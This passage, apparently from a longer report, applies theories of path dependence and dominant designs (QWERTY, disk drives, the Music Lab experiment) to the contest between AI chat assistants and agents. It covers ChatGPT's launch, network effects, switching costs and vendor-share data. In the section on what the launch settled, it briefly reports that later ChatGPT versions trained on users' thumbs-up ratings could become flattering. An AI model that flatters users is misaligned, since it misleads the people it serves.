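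Cowan also argued that there are good scientific and engineering reasons to think another design could have been superior after the same amount of development. This claim is much harder to establish because nobody can give the losing reactors the orders and engineering work that light water received, whereas Strong could time typists on two keyboards. Even if Cowan is right, the power companies that bought light-water reactors made a sensible choice given what engineers then knew how to build.

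### Running the same market eight times

All of these cases require a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts avoided the guess by running one market several times. In their *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), often called the Music Lab study, 14,341 people visited a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers assigned everyone else at random to one of eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with no downloads, so any differences between worlds in which songs got ahead first were due to chance.

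The researchers measured quality by the choices of the group that saw no download counts. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly in any world, and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th for quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers made popularity more prominent by listing songs in order of downloads, the gap between hits and failures widened and the winners became harder to predict.

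In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed visitors a false ranking that reversed the popular and unpopular songs. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs regained their popularity in the long run.

Free songs differ from typewriters and reactors because listeners don't need to choose the same song as anyone else, and downloading one song doesn't make it harder to choose a different one later. The experiments therefore test how far people follow one another, but not lock-in. Switching costs should make an early lead last longer. On the other hand, a company that spends $125 on a machine will probably compare its options more carefully than someone downloading a free song.

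### How large a loss can last

Puffert's strongest example of a large and lasting loss is the small, antiquated wagons in which British railways carried coal until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and others owned many of the old wagons, and regulation obliged the railways either to carry them at fixed rates or to compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons. The old wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines.

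Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons because they allowed small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited from those. Even so, the case may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test for an avoidable error, because Scott did not estimate the cost of changing the ownership and regulation sooner.

The coal wagons are unusual because somebody could calculate the loss. For keyboards the loss appears small, and for reactors nobody knows its size. There is therefore fairly good evidence that early events can decide between close rivals, but much weaker evidence that they often lock in a far worse technology. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because a design that loses early usually stops improving, so later tests cannot show how good it would have become.

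## How a dominant design forms, and what would count as one in AI

The people in Arthur's model choose between two finished technologies, but in a young industry engineers are still working out what the product should be. Early cars ran on steam, electricity or petrol, and drivers steered some of them with a tiller. This variety usually ends when one configuration, which researchers call a dominant design, accounts for most of the products in its class and rivals copy it. If the chat assistant or the agent has already become a dominant design, it is probably late to steer AI toward a different one with little effort.

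### From many designs to one

William Abernathy and James Utterback developed the idea of a dominant design in 1978 from a study of the car industry. Utterback's *Innovation and Industrial Evolution in Manufacturing Industries* reprints their description of how an industry matures. In the "fluid" state, a few firms sell crude, expensive products that differ widely. Nobody is sure which qualities customers will care about, so firms change the product often and build it with skilled workers and general-purpose tools. In the "transitional" state, at least one design sells enough to justify special machinery. In the "specific" state, a few large firms sell nearly identical products and compete on price. They avoid major changes because a new product would mean rebuilding the factory.

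Ford went through this process in about twenty years. Between 1905 and 1909 it developed and sold five different engines, with two to six cylinders, made in a factory organised like a workshop. It then settled on the Model T, and within 15 years a highly specialised plant was making 2 million engines of that design a year.

A dominant design is often a good combination of existing ideas rather than the most advanced product. Other aircraft beat the Douglas DC-3 airliner of the 1930s on size, speed or range, but no other big, fast, long-distance plane was as cheap to run. Utterback identifies no major innovation in commercial aircraft between 1936 and when jets arrived in the 1950s, although small refinements cut operating costs per passenger-mile by a further 50%.

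Anderson and Tushman (1990) described a cycle that can repeat. A technical breakthrough, or discontinuity, begins an era of ferment, in which rival versions of the new technology compete. A dominant design ends the ferment, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. They tested this against the histories of cement (1888–1980), glass (1893–1980) and minicomputers (1958–1982).

*Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs* (Murmann and Frenken, 2006) quotes a rule that earlier researchers used to decide when a design had become dominant. One configuration, or a narrow range of them, must account for over 50% of new product sales or new process installations and keep a 50% share for at least four years. The rule counts only new purchases, so a design can qualify as dominant while many older machines are still in use.

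Where patents were not a significant factor, a single dominant design generally followed each breakthrough. The first version of the breakthrough never became the dominant design, and the dominant design always lagged behind the best performance available. Sales always peaked after the dominant design emerged, so rapid growth doesn't show that the choice of design is still open. Most of the technical progress came during the eras of ferment, before a dominant design emerged, which is a reason to worry about settling on one too soon.

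Anderson and Tushman also found that the length of the ferment depended on how the breakthrough affected existing skills. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Design*, a set of study notes on their article, lists their hypotheses. They expected a long ferment and a standard set by newcomers if a breakthrough makes old skills useless, and a standard set by established firms if it builds on those skills. AI agents mostly run on the same models as chat products, which suggests that the contest over agents could be short and that today's leading AI companies will settle it. However, evidence from cement kilns and glass furnaces is weak support for a prediction about AI.

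None of this shows that luck helped decide the winner. Murmann and Frenken found five kinds of explanation in the literature for why a design becomes dominant: it was the best technical compromise, it gained economies of scale, it benefited from network effects, its sponsors outmanoeuvred their rivals, or interested parties negotiated it. Under most of these explanations, early events could easily change the winner, but a design that won as the best compromise would probably have won even if early events had gone differently.

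### Core parts and outer parts

Whether an industry has a dominant design also depends on the level of detail at which one examines the product. In Abernathy's history of the car, the internal combustion engine had beaten steam and electricity by 1902, but the V-8 version became dominant only in the 1930s. One study of video recorders identified the rotating two-head scanner that reads the tape as the dominant design, while a later study identified the VHS format. Betamax machines also used such a scanner, so the scanner design was settled while VHS and Betamax were still competing.

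Murmann and Frenken treat a product as a hierarchy of parts, each of which can go through its own cycle. An aircraft contains wings, wings contain flaps, and flaps contain rivets. A part belongs to the core if changing it affects many of the things users care about, and to the periphery if it affects only one or two. An industry has a dominant design when most of its products share the same core parts, even if their peripheral parts differ.

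Core parts are hard to change because they affect many functions at once. Suppose a change to a part is equally likely to improve or worsen each function it affects, independently of the others. If the part affects one function, half of all changes are improvements, but if it affects five, only one in 32 improves all five. Engineers who replace a core part usually have to adjust many other parts to make the product work as well as it did before.

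Fixing the core also makes the remaining search much smaller. Murmann and Frenken illustrate this with a reconstruction of the choices open to early glider builders, who had to settle the number of wings, their arrangement, angle and span, and five other features. The variants that researchers explored could combine in 12,960,000 ways. Fixing the first four features leaves 6,000. Builders can explore those far more thoroughly, but they stop considering the other 12,954,000. The choice also steers later research. Murmann and Frenken quote Kim Clark's observation that engineers would have had to solve different problems, including battery chemistry, if cars had been electric instead of petrol.

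### Four levels of an AI system

Murmann and Frenken's approach can also be applied to AI, although they developed it long before today's chatbots. An AI product has at least four levels at which developers might converge.

| Level | What developers decide | Do assistants and agents share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | The network's structure and the data it learns from | Yes |
| Training by reinforcement on tasks | Which attempts earn a reward, such as a helpful reply or a repaired program | Partly |
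| Harness | Which tools the model can use, how long it runs and when it stops for approval | Partly |
| Interface | Whether the user sees a chat box, a code editor or a list of jobs | Sometimes |

Developers make a pretrained model by training a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Nearly every leading language model starts this way, so this level has something close to a dominant design. But like the scanner in the video recorder, the pretrained model doesn't determine whether assistants or agents will prevail, because developers build both on it.

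In reinforcement training, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. A developer could reward a model for fixing the invoice program without help, or for stopping to ask about the due date, which the firm should decide.

The harness and the interface are easier to change. According to the research firm Sacra, the company behind the code editor Cursor offers outside developers a kit with the same harness and models as its desktop and command-line products. Developers can run Cursor's agents on their own machines, in Cursor's cloud or inside other products. Because the same harness works under several interfaces, the interface looks like an outer part.

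The division of work between a person and an AI system depends heavily on when the harness stops for approval and what the interface shows. If those were the only factors, a company could change the division with a software update. Reinforcement training might make it harder to reverse. A model rewarded only for finishing long jobs may be bad at judging when to ask, and changing the interface wouldn't fix that. Researchers would have to measure how large this effect is. A funder who wants to keep assistants viable might therefore do more by paying for training tasks that reward good questions than by paying for another chat interface.

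### Coding tools from 2021 to 2026

Coding tools have gone through more of these changes than most AI products. GitHub previewed Copilot in 2021 as an autocomplete tool. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, toolmakers added chat. The Stack describes the usual arrangement in Copilot, Cursor and similar products as a chat pane beside a familiar-looking code editor. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that runs in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The same year, OpenAI released a version of Codex that carries out jobs on remote computers.

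Cursor's chief executive, Truell (2026), divides this history into three eras in *The third era of AI software development*. According to daily.dev's summary of his post, autocomplete came first, then agents that work while the programmer waits, and now agents that work for longer in the cloud. In April 2026 the company released Cursor 3, which InfoQ describes as built from scratch around managing several agents at once instead of editing files.

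Pricing changed too. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #3* explains that flat subscriptions worked while people typed the requests, because people read slowly, take breaks and stop for the day. An agent can keep reading files, running tests and trying again for hours. GitHub had charged about the same for a short question as for a long agent session, but on 1 June 2026 it began moving Copilot to credits based on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

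These tools have mostly added agents to the earlier designs rather than replaced them, though the answer depends on which part of the product one examines. Copilot's paid plans still include ordinary autocomplete, which doesn't use credits. GitHub's new pricing separates autocomplete from everything else, grouping chat with agents. Cursor 3's users can switch back to the full editor at any time. In one afternoon, the programmer with the invoice bug could give the crash to an agent, ask in chat how other firms treat the end of February, and accept a suggested line while writing a test.

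The change to the main screen is better evidence of replacement. Cursor used to open on code with AI beside it, but Cursor 3 puts the agents first. Zach Lloyd, who founded the coding tool Warp, told The Stack that starting with a prompt instead of code was "a big change in muscle memory". As with touch typing, learned skills could make this change last. If new programmers learn only to manage agents, the editor may survive as a feature that few of them know how to use.

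Cursor had 2.5 autocomplete users for every agent user in March 2025 and reported two agent users for every autocomplete user in February 2026. This is a large shift inside one company, but it doesn't settle whether agents are replacing autocomplete, because the ratios don't show how many people use both. Stronger evidence of replacement would be vendors dropping autocomplete and chat, or customers no longer using them even when they cost nothing extra.

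### Can anyone recognise a dominant design in time?

Anderson and Tushman held that a dominant design can be known only in retrospect. If they were right, the concept is of little use to a funder, because the evidence comes after the cheap opportunities have gone. Utterback and Fernando Suarez disagreed, arguing that firms leaving an industry, rivals copying one another and a shrinking variety of products are all visible earlier.

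Hard disk drives are the best test of this, because researchers recorded the features of each firm's models year by year. *Strategies for Survival in Fast-Changing Industries* (Christensen, Suarez and Utterback, 1996) traced four features that became standard. One was IBM's Winchester architecture, introduced in 1973, which sealed the disks and the heads that read them inside a dust-free case. It appeared in 1% of new drives in 1975, 12% in 1980 and 88% in 1985.

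If the four-year rule is applied to new models instead of sales, the Winchester design could not have met it before 1985, because the design still made up far less than half of new models in 1980. But the number of manufacturers had begun to fall after 1983, when a new firm, Maxtor, announced the first drive with all four features. Someone tracking new models could have seen the industry converging before the design met the rule.

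A single year's figures could still have misled that observer. In 1982, 43% of new drives had a flat "pancake" motor under the disks, and 42% used a stepper motor to move the heads. The stepper motor had almost disappeared by 1987, while the pancake motor was in 98% of new drives by 1990. Knowing the stepper motor's technical limits would have been more useful than knowing its market share. It moved the heads in fixed steps and could not correct for disks that expanded as they warmed, so the data tracks had to stay far apart.

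The disk drive study also complicates the advice to act early. Firms that entered just before the dominant design emerged had an especially good chance of survival. Those that entered many years earlier were more likely to fail, perhaps because they had learned to make many different products in small numbers. Manufacturers also kept improving drives after settling on a standard, going from 450 tracks per inch in 1983 to 4,500 in 1994 by using better components within the same architecture.

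Exits are a weaker signal of a dominant design. The number of American carmakers peaked at 75 in 1923, 14 years after the Model T, and 23 of them left or merged in the next two years. Utterback and Suarez later treated the all-steel closed body as the car's dominant design, but a researcher who already knows when firms left can look for a design that fits the date. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Technological extinctions of industrial firms*, Klepper and Simons disputed some proposed dominant designs and argued that others came at the wrong time to explain the exits. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes the tyre industry's wave of exits in the 1920s to the Banbury mixer, invented in 1916. Firms may leave because they can't keep up with a new production method, regardless of the product's design.

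AI coding tools show early signs of imitation. *Cursor is following Codex and Intent into the world of agent orchestration*, a newsletter article, argues that the best tools are converging on one kind of screen for managing agents. This is one commentator's impression, and a count of features across all the main products would be more convincing. The models themselves do not yet seem interchangeable, because their prices differ so much. The Decoder lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 87 cents, though a cheaper model may cost more overall if it needs several attempts.

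Utterback also reports four signs that George White proposed in 1978 for recognising a dominant design early. Such a design usually removes a basic technical limit without imposing a severe new one, makes improvements to other parts more valuable, opens new markets and builds on existing operations. Coding agents fit some of this well. They work on the same files and run the same tests as programmers, a better model makes the whole harness more useful, and they remove the limit set by how fast a person can type. But someone has to pay for the extra tokens and check the extra code, and if the spending and the checking grow as fast as the output, agents would lack White's first sign.

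### What chat and agents would need to pass

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Even if chat had made up more than half of all new sales of AI products from that day, the earliest it could complete four years above half is the end of November 2026. At Cursor, agent users overtook autocomplete users between March 2025 and February 2026. If the same change had happened across the whole market in that period, and in sales rather than users, agents could complete four years above half between March 2029 and February 2030.

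Four years may also be the wrong length of time. It is a small part of the 92 years of cement-making that Anderson and Tushman studied, but nearly the entire history of chat as a mass-market product. Murmann and Frenken warn that a researcher's choice of interval can determine whether they find a dominant design at all. They prefer to treat dominance as a matter of degree and to report how they measured it. An analyst could then say that chat was dominant by one measure in 2024 and less so in 2026.

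The analyst must also decide what counts as the same design. The ChatGPT of 2022 answered from what it had learned in training, while a later chat product may search the web and run programs before it replies. Both are chat products if she classifies them by appearance, but a chat box that starts an hour of unsupervised work counts as an agent if she classifies by whether the user or the system takes the next step.

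Even with a clear definition, the result depends on what she counts. For example, ten programmers with the same subscription might each ask 20 questions in chat in one day, at 2,000 tokens per question. Four of them might also give an agent five jobs each that day, at 500,000 tokens per job.

| What the analyst counts | Chat | Agents | Which has more than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions that include it | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Both |
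| People who use it | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | Chat |
| Requests | 200 | 20 | Chat, with 91% |
| Tokens | 0.4 million | 10 million | Agents, with 96% |

Anderson and Tushman's rule is based on sales, which can't separate the two designs in this example because everyone buys them together. Of the other rows in the table, tokens would be useful to a company planning data centres, and the number of people to someone designing a training course. A regulator concerned with oversight would need to know how many consequential decisions took effect before anyone approved them, a figure that isn't in the table.

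## How ChatGPT made the chat assistant the standard format

The case for calling chat a dominant design starts on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT on the web as a free "research preview". The people who built it have since described the decision in some detail, so we can ask whether a small change in the events of that autumn would have given people a different way of working with AI, or would only have changed when chat caught on and which company introduced it.

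### What was new

Very little of the technology in ChatGPT was new when it launched. Developers had been using GPT-3 since 2020, and could try it in the Playground, a web page where the model continued whatever text they typed. If they typed a question, the model might answer it, or it might add more questions, as if completing a list. OpenAI trained a later model, InstructGPT, to follow instructions instead. Programmers were already using Copilot to complete lines of code. The model behind ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, according to OpenAI's launch post (2022).

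OpenAI mainly changed how the model learned to reply. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI mixed these with InstructGPT's training examples, which it had rewritten as dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies, and further training made the model favour the kind they ranked highly. The launch post compares the two models' responses to a request about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 and then answered as if the visit had happened.

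Andrew Mayne, host of OpenAI's podcast, recalls in one episode (OpenAI, 2025) that ChatGPT's underlying model scored about the same as one that had already been available for months. He remembers the difference being the interface and the reduced need for careful prompting. Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that staff saw the preview as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology and a way to collect feedback.

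### A preview its makers planned to shut down

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the product's origins in *Nick Turley*, an August 2025 episode of Lenny's Podcast. A group of volunteers spent a couple of months building prototypes on GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained but not yet released. One prototype joined meetings and another helped with code. Whenever the group tested one of these specialised tools, people wanted to use it for something else. So the group decided to release something open-ended to see how people used it. Chat was "the simplest way to ship", and they finished in ten days. They planned to collect data over the holidays and then wind the product down.

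The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article that gives a slightly different sequence. According to Forbes, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, shelved the chatbot in the autumn to concentrate on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on inside the company. In both versions, OpenAI tried specialised tools and gave up on them because their users weren't satisfied.

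Expectations were low. The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions. Mark Chen, now the chief research officer, recalls that about five of the answers were acceptable. Some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a report that Willison (2023) quotes. It had a million users within five days, and Turley at first thought the dashboard had broken.

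These accounts come from the company itself, some of them nearly three years later, and a surprise hit makes a better story than a plan. An email from the time suggests more calculation. On 1 October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board about releasing a small language model that people could run at home. In the email, which Willison reproduces from a later court case, Altman wanted to do this "before Stability or someone else does", partly because it would make it harder for new efforts to get funding. That was a different product, but Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* reports that Altman also hoped to beat a competitor to market with ChatGPT.

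### How much of the rush was due to chat

GPT-3 took about 24 months to reach a million sign-ups, according to an Altman tweet that *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* quotes. ChatGPT reached a million roughly 150 times as fast, but the chat format was only part of the reason. GPT-3 had a waiting list for well over a year and charged by the amount of text, while ChatGPT was free and open to anyone. In *Inside ChatGPT*, podcast host Rachitsky counts the lack of a waiting list among the "accidental decisions that changed history".

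A fairer comparison is with text-davinci-003, a related model that OpenAI released to developers the same week. Like ChatGPT, it had been trained on human rankings, as VentureBeat reported at the time, but it caused no comparable rush. This comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the chat format, because using text-davinci-003 required a developer account. Nobody knows how many people would have tried a free, open page that only continued their text.

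The later figures are less certain. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, a number that MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) attributes to "some estimates". At about the same time, Forbes's *The AI Era Begins Right Now* put the number at five million or more. That looks much too low, because by March 2023, 14% of American adults, or about 36 million people, told the Pew Research Center that they had tried ChatGPT.

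### The rivals of 2022

Several companies had conversational systems that year, and two had opened theirs to the public before OpenAI did. The table also includes Galactica, which wrote scientific text rather than holding conversations, because it shows what a company risked by releasing a language model early.

| System | What happened | Likely reason it didn't set the format |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | Announced in 2021; limited demonstrations for people who signed up, from August 2022 | Few people had access, and only to set exercises |
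| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | Open to Americans from August 2022 | Its answers were weak and sometimes offensive |
| Character.AI | Open test version from September 2022 | It offered invented characters to talk to, not help with work |
| Galactica (Meta) | Public demonstration on 15 November 2022, withdrawn after three days | It produced convincing but false science |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Working in 2022, released in March 2023 | Anthropic held it back, partly to avoid speeding up competition |

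Google and Anthropic had the technology but chose to wait before releasing it. Meta released two systems, but one was poor and the other embarrassed the company within days. Character.AI's product had a format close to ChatGPT's and was similarly open, but it was made for entertainment. ChatGPT differed from all of these because anyone could use it for free for almost any task.

### Would chat have won anyway?

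A general chat product would almost certainly have appeared without ChatGPT. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four other companies had a 30% chance of releasing one within two years. If their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, even though no single company was likely to release one. Their decisions weren't independent, because one public failure like Galactica could discourage all of them, which lowers the figure. But OpenAI had already decided to make a consumer product and would probably have tried again, which raises the overall chance.

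It is harder to judge how much later a chat assistant would otherwise have launched. Rivals' release dates don't help much, because ChatGPT changed them. MIT Technology Review described Google as "stung into action" and hurrying out its own chatbot. OpenAI's plans are better evidence. Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* recounts that by August 2022 OpenAI was giving a customer, the video company Waymark, private access to what became GPT-4 and encouraging it to explore new products. Mayne also remembers that OpenAI usually held anything that missed a certain date in November until February, though Turley thought the company was more flexible. If Sutskever's test had stopped the launch, a delay of a few months seems most likely. If OpenAI had given up on chat altogether, the delay could have been a year or more, since the other companies with good systems were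 in no hurry.

Which company would reach a mass audience first was the most open of the three. OpenAI was the favourite because it had GPT-4 and was willing to release something. But if Character.AI had been first, people might have thought of AI as a set of companions. If Google had been first, it might have presented chat as an extra feature of search.

Chat also had a technical advantage over something closer to an agent. Sutskever's test suggests a model that handled a hard question acceptably about half the time. At that rate, a job with five such steps in a row, and nobody checking between them, would succeed about once in 32 attempts. In a chat, the person reads each reply and can discard the bad ones. New users also had almost nothing to learn, because they already knew how to hold a conversation. Chat therefore suited the models of 2022 much as QWERTY suited Sholes's typebars, but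 the advantage of having a person check each reply was likely to shrink as models became more reliable.

The accidents of that November therefore probably determined the date and the company more than the format. The failed prototypes of specialised tools support this reading. They were the most likely alternatives because OpenAI wanted them to work, but people kept trying to use them for everything. That favours a general product, though not necessarily one that takes turns and gives a single reply, since it could also have shown several answers side by side.

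### What the launch settled

Google followed with Bard and Microsoft with a chat version of Bing. Turley needed a subscription quickly because demand kept taking the site down, so he posted a Google Form with four pricing questions on the chat service Discord and settled on $20 a month. In an extract published by Willison, he says many other companies then charged the same, and he still wonders what would have happened if his team had chosen the slightly higher price it was debating. This is close to Arthur's small event, although a price is easier to change than a keyboard layout.

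The launch also helped establish the conversation as the unit of training. By rewriting its older instructions as dialogue, OpenAI trained the model to take turns. This may not be very hard to undo, because a company can also convert dialogue into records of longer tasks. Which replies the trainers reward may matter more. OpenAI acknowledged in the launch post that the model would ideally ask about an ambiguous request but usually guessed, and that trainers' preference for long answers had made it wordy. Chen describes a related problem in later versions, which learned partly from users' thumbs-up ratings and could become flattering if OpenAI gave those ratings too much weight.

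ChatGPT may also have changed what people think AI is. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) suggest that because people met AI as a fluent conversation partner, they came to treat fluency as the mark of general intelligence. They also suggest that a product with 100 million users brought OpenAI legal exposure and regulatory attention that a research laboratory doesn't face, and that this narrowed what it could pursue afterwards. They label the first claim a hypothesis, hedge the second, and test neither. Turley doesn't regard the format as final, and compares ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the text-only system that came before Windows.

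### Chat as a choice of values

Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues make the fullest case against the format in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026), a paper for FAccT, a computing conference on fairness and accountability. They argue that companies chose chat because they valued conversational generality over specialised tools, accountability and avoiding long-term social costs, and that chat is not a neutral interface.

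They argue that a search engine shows a list of sources for the user to compare, while a chatbot usually gives one confident answer and hides what it left out. In their account, users stop comparing sources and gradually lose the skill. Employers then begin to expect everyone to use chatbots, so money flows into the data centres that run them, and alternatives become harder to find. The last steps are a form of increasing returns, although Ghosh and colleagues don't model them. They want more non-conversational tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and interfaces with sliders or editable rules. They also want governments to favour such tools in their purchasing, and chatbots to offer several answers to questions that have more than one.

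The evidence is weaker than the argument. Ghosh and colleagues relied on other people's studies, many of which aren't about chat, and ran no experiment of their own. Their figure of $6.7 billion in public health costs for 2023 covers American data centres in general. Some of their examples of deepfakes came from image generators. They exclude customer service bots from their definition of a chatbot, but later cite LimeChat, a company that sells them, as an example of chatbots replacing workers. They also cite a finding that models from different companies gave one of the same two answers when asked for a metaphor about time. That repetition comes from the models, and would presumably persist if people used them through sliders instead of chat.

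The best reply starts from a table in the paper's appendix, which rates how strongly nine kinds of harm are associated with different types of AI. Seven of the nine are strongly associated with AI in general or with language models, even without a chat interface. None is strongly associated with chatbots that don't use language models. The other two, the loss of users' agency and the damage to relationships, are strongly associated only with chatbots that do. By these ratings, replacing the chat box would leave most of the problem in place. The ratings are the judgement of Ghosh and colleagues, not measurements, so they don't show that chat is harmless, but they do show that the case against chat in particular rests mostly on those two harms.

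Of the two, agency matters more to the choice between assistants and agents, and here chat may not be the worst option, since an unsupervised agent may act before its user has seen anything. Ghosh and colleagues compare chat mainly with specialised tools, so their paper is little help in comparing it with agents. An experiment could give two groups the same model, one through an ordinary chat box and one through a screen that shows several answers with their sources, and later test what each group can do unaided. Until someone runs it, the interface's effect will be hard to separate from the model's.

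## Network effects, data feedback and switching costs in AI products

ChatGPT's fast start would give it a lasting advantage only if new users made the product more attractive to later ones, either directly or through the data they generate, or if existing users found it hard to leave. In AI products, these effects could protect a single company or a way of working that every company sells. The second kind of protection matters more for the choice between assistants and agents.

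### What other users add

The economists Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro set out the standard theory of network effects in 1985. A telephone has a direct network effect, because each new subscriber is one more person to call. A computer has an indirect network effect, because more owners attract more software makers, and the new programs make the computer more useful even to an owner who never contacts the others.

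AI assistants have only a weak direct network effect. The programmer with the invoice bug gets much the same answer whether a thousand people or a hundred million use the product that day. She benefits if her colleagues use it too, because they can share instructions and past conversations, but one office can get that benefit without anyone else using the product.

Indirect effects matter more for agents, which need connections to other software to use it. Suppose a connector to an accounting program costs $50,000 to build and earns its maker $1 per user. It is worth building for an agent with 60,000 users but not for a rival with 40,000, so the larger agent becomes more useful and grows further. If one connector worked with both agents, its maker could sell to all 100,000 users, and the larger vendor would lose this advantage. Katz and Shapiro therefore expected firms with large networks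 to resist compatibility and firms with small ones to welcome it. Shared connectors, which common protocols make possible, can weaken one vendor's lead while still making agents in general more useful relative to chatbots that can't access accounting software.

### From use to data and back

Companies also hope for a data flywheel, in which use produces data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more use. If the programmer corrects a due date set by an AI system from early March to the end of February, the vendor could record the change and train the next model on it. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish learning that improves a product for everybody from learning that improves it only for the customer who supplied the data. Handling month ends better for all firms attracts new customers, while storing the preferences of the programmer's firm only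 gives that firm a reason to stay.

Data feedback gives a leading vendor less of an advantage as data accumulates. Suppose every tenfold increase in corrections halves a model's error rate, and one million corrections bring it to 8%. A vendor with ten million corrections then has an error rate of 4%, four percentage points lower than a rival with one million. Once the vendor has a billion and the rival a hundred million, the rates are 1% and 2%. The leader still has ten times as much data, but fewer customers will notice a gap of one percentage point.

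A rival may not need customers' data. OpenAI's own trainers wrote conversations to train the first ChatGPT, and a competitor can hire people to do the same or generate examples with an existing model. In coding, it can train a model on whether its attempted bug fixes pass a set of tests.

Privacy also limits the data feedback loop. A firm with confidential records may forbid its vendor to keep them, so a vendor that keeps more data may lose some of the customers who would have supplied it. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, lists data retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model among the company's troubles in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue grew by "only" 45% in three months.

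### What a customer loses by leaving

Losing a product's memory of its user is one switching cost. Suppose the programmer would need four hours, worth $50 each, to re-create her saved instructions and explain her projects to a new assistant. If the new assistant charged $20 a month less, she would recover that $200 in ten months. She could avoid much of this cost by keeping both products for a while and using the new one only for new projects.

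Integrations usually cost more to replace. A company that has connected an AI system to its customer records must recheck permissions and retest everything when it switches to a model that behaves a little differently. If its engineers designed the software to work with several models, switching costs far less.

Contracts seem to hold customers less than one might expect. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, finds that large buyers use contracts to get discounts and seldom promise extra spending in return, according to an article on Freedom Bunker. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* advises buyers to resist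 long contracts.

Anthropic's high net revenue retention doesn't by itself show that customers are locked in. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts the figure at about 900% in September 2026, which means that a group of customers who paid $100 a year earlier now paid about $900. Customers might spend more because they can't easily leave, or because they have found more work for the product, even if they are free to leave.

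### Which vendors American firms pay

Ramp handles card payments and invoices for more than 70,000 American businesses and publishes a monthly index of the AI companies they pay. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in the index's April 2026 data. Ramp then changed its method, and Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) gave new figures for May and described Anthropic as "remaining the leader". But it reported that Anthropic had risen 2.5 points that month and OpenAI had fallen 0.1, which implies that OpenAI was still ahead in April under the new method.

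| Month in 2026 | Method | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Original | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April (implied) | Revised | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May | Revised | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| July | Revised | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| October | Revised | 44.8% | 40.6% |

The July figures come from Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* (2026) and the October figures from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also grew, from 4% of firms in July to 6.3% in October. If user data gave a vendor a decisive advantage, OpenAI's head start should have made these gains much harder.

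Many firms multi-home, meaning they use several competing products at once. In October, 56.8% of firms in the index paid for AI. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of firms paid both, which is half of those that paid for any AI. Ramp Economics Lab also found that the 1% of firms with the highest AI spending per employee bought from several vendors.

Kharazian argues that the pace of development "overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness", and Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports, using Ramp's data, that firms switch models based on performance, price and restrictions on data. The shares in the table support only the narrower conclusion that firms readily added a second vendor. OpenAI's share rose slightly between May and October while Anthropic's was growing, so there is little sign that firms dropped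 their first vendor.

The index also counts a firm with one subscription as much as a firm that spends millions, although 1% of businesses account for 80% of the spending on the two companies. It leaves out free use and may miss models that firms buy through a cloud provider. Ramp's customers are not a random sample. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, a figure that closely matches Ramp's count of its own customers but may be far too high for the whole economy.

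### Changing vendor without changing the way of working

Even if firms could change vendors at no cost, the interaction paradigm might still be locked in. Once the typewriter industry had settled on QWERTY, an office could buy a different make of typewriter without retraining its typists. Similarly, a firm that moves from Anthropic's Claude Code to OpenAI's Codex changes suppliers, but its programmers still give a job to an agent and review the result. The move is easy partly because the two products are so alike, so low switching costs between vendors may be a sign that the paradigm has settled.

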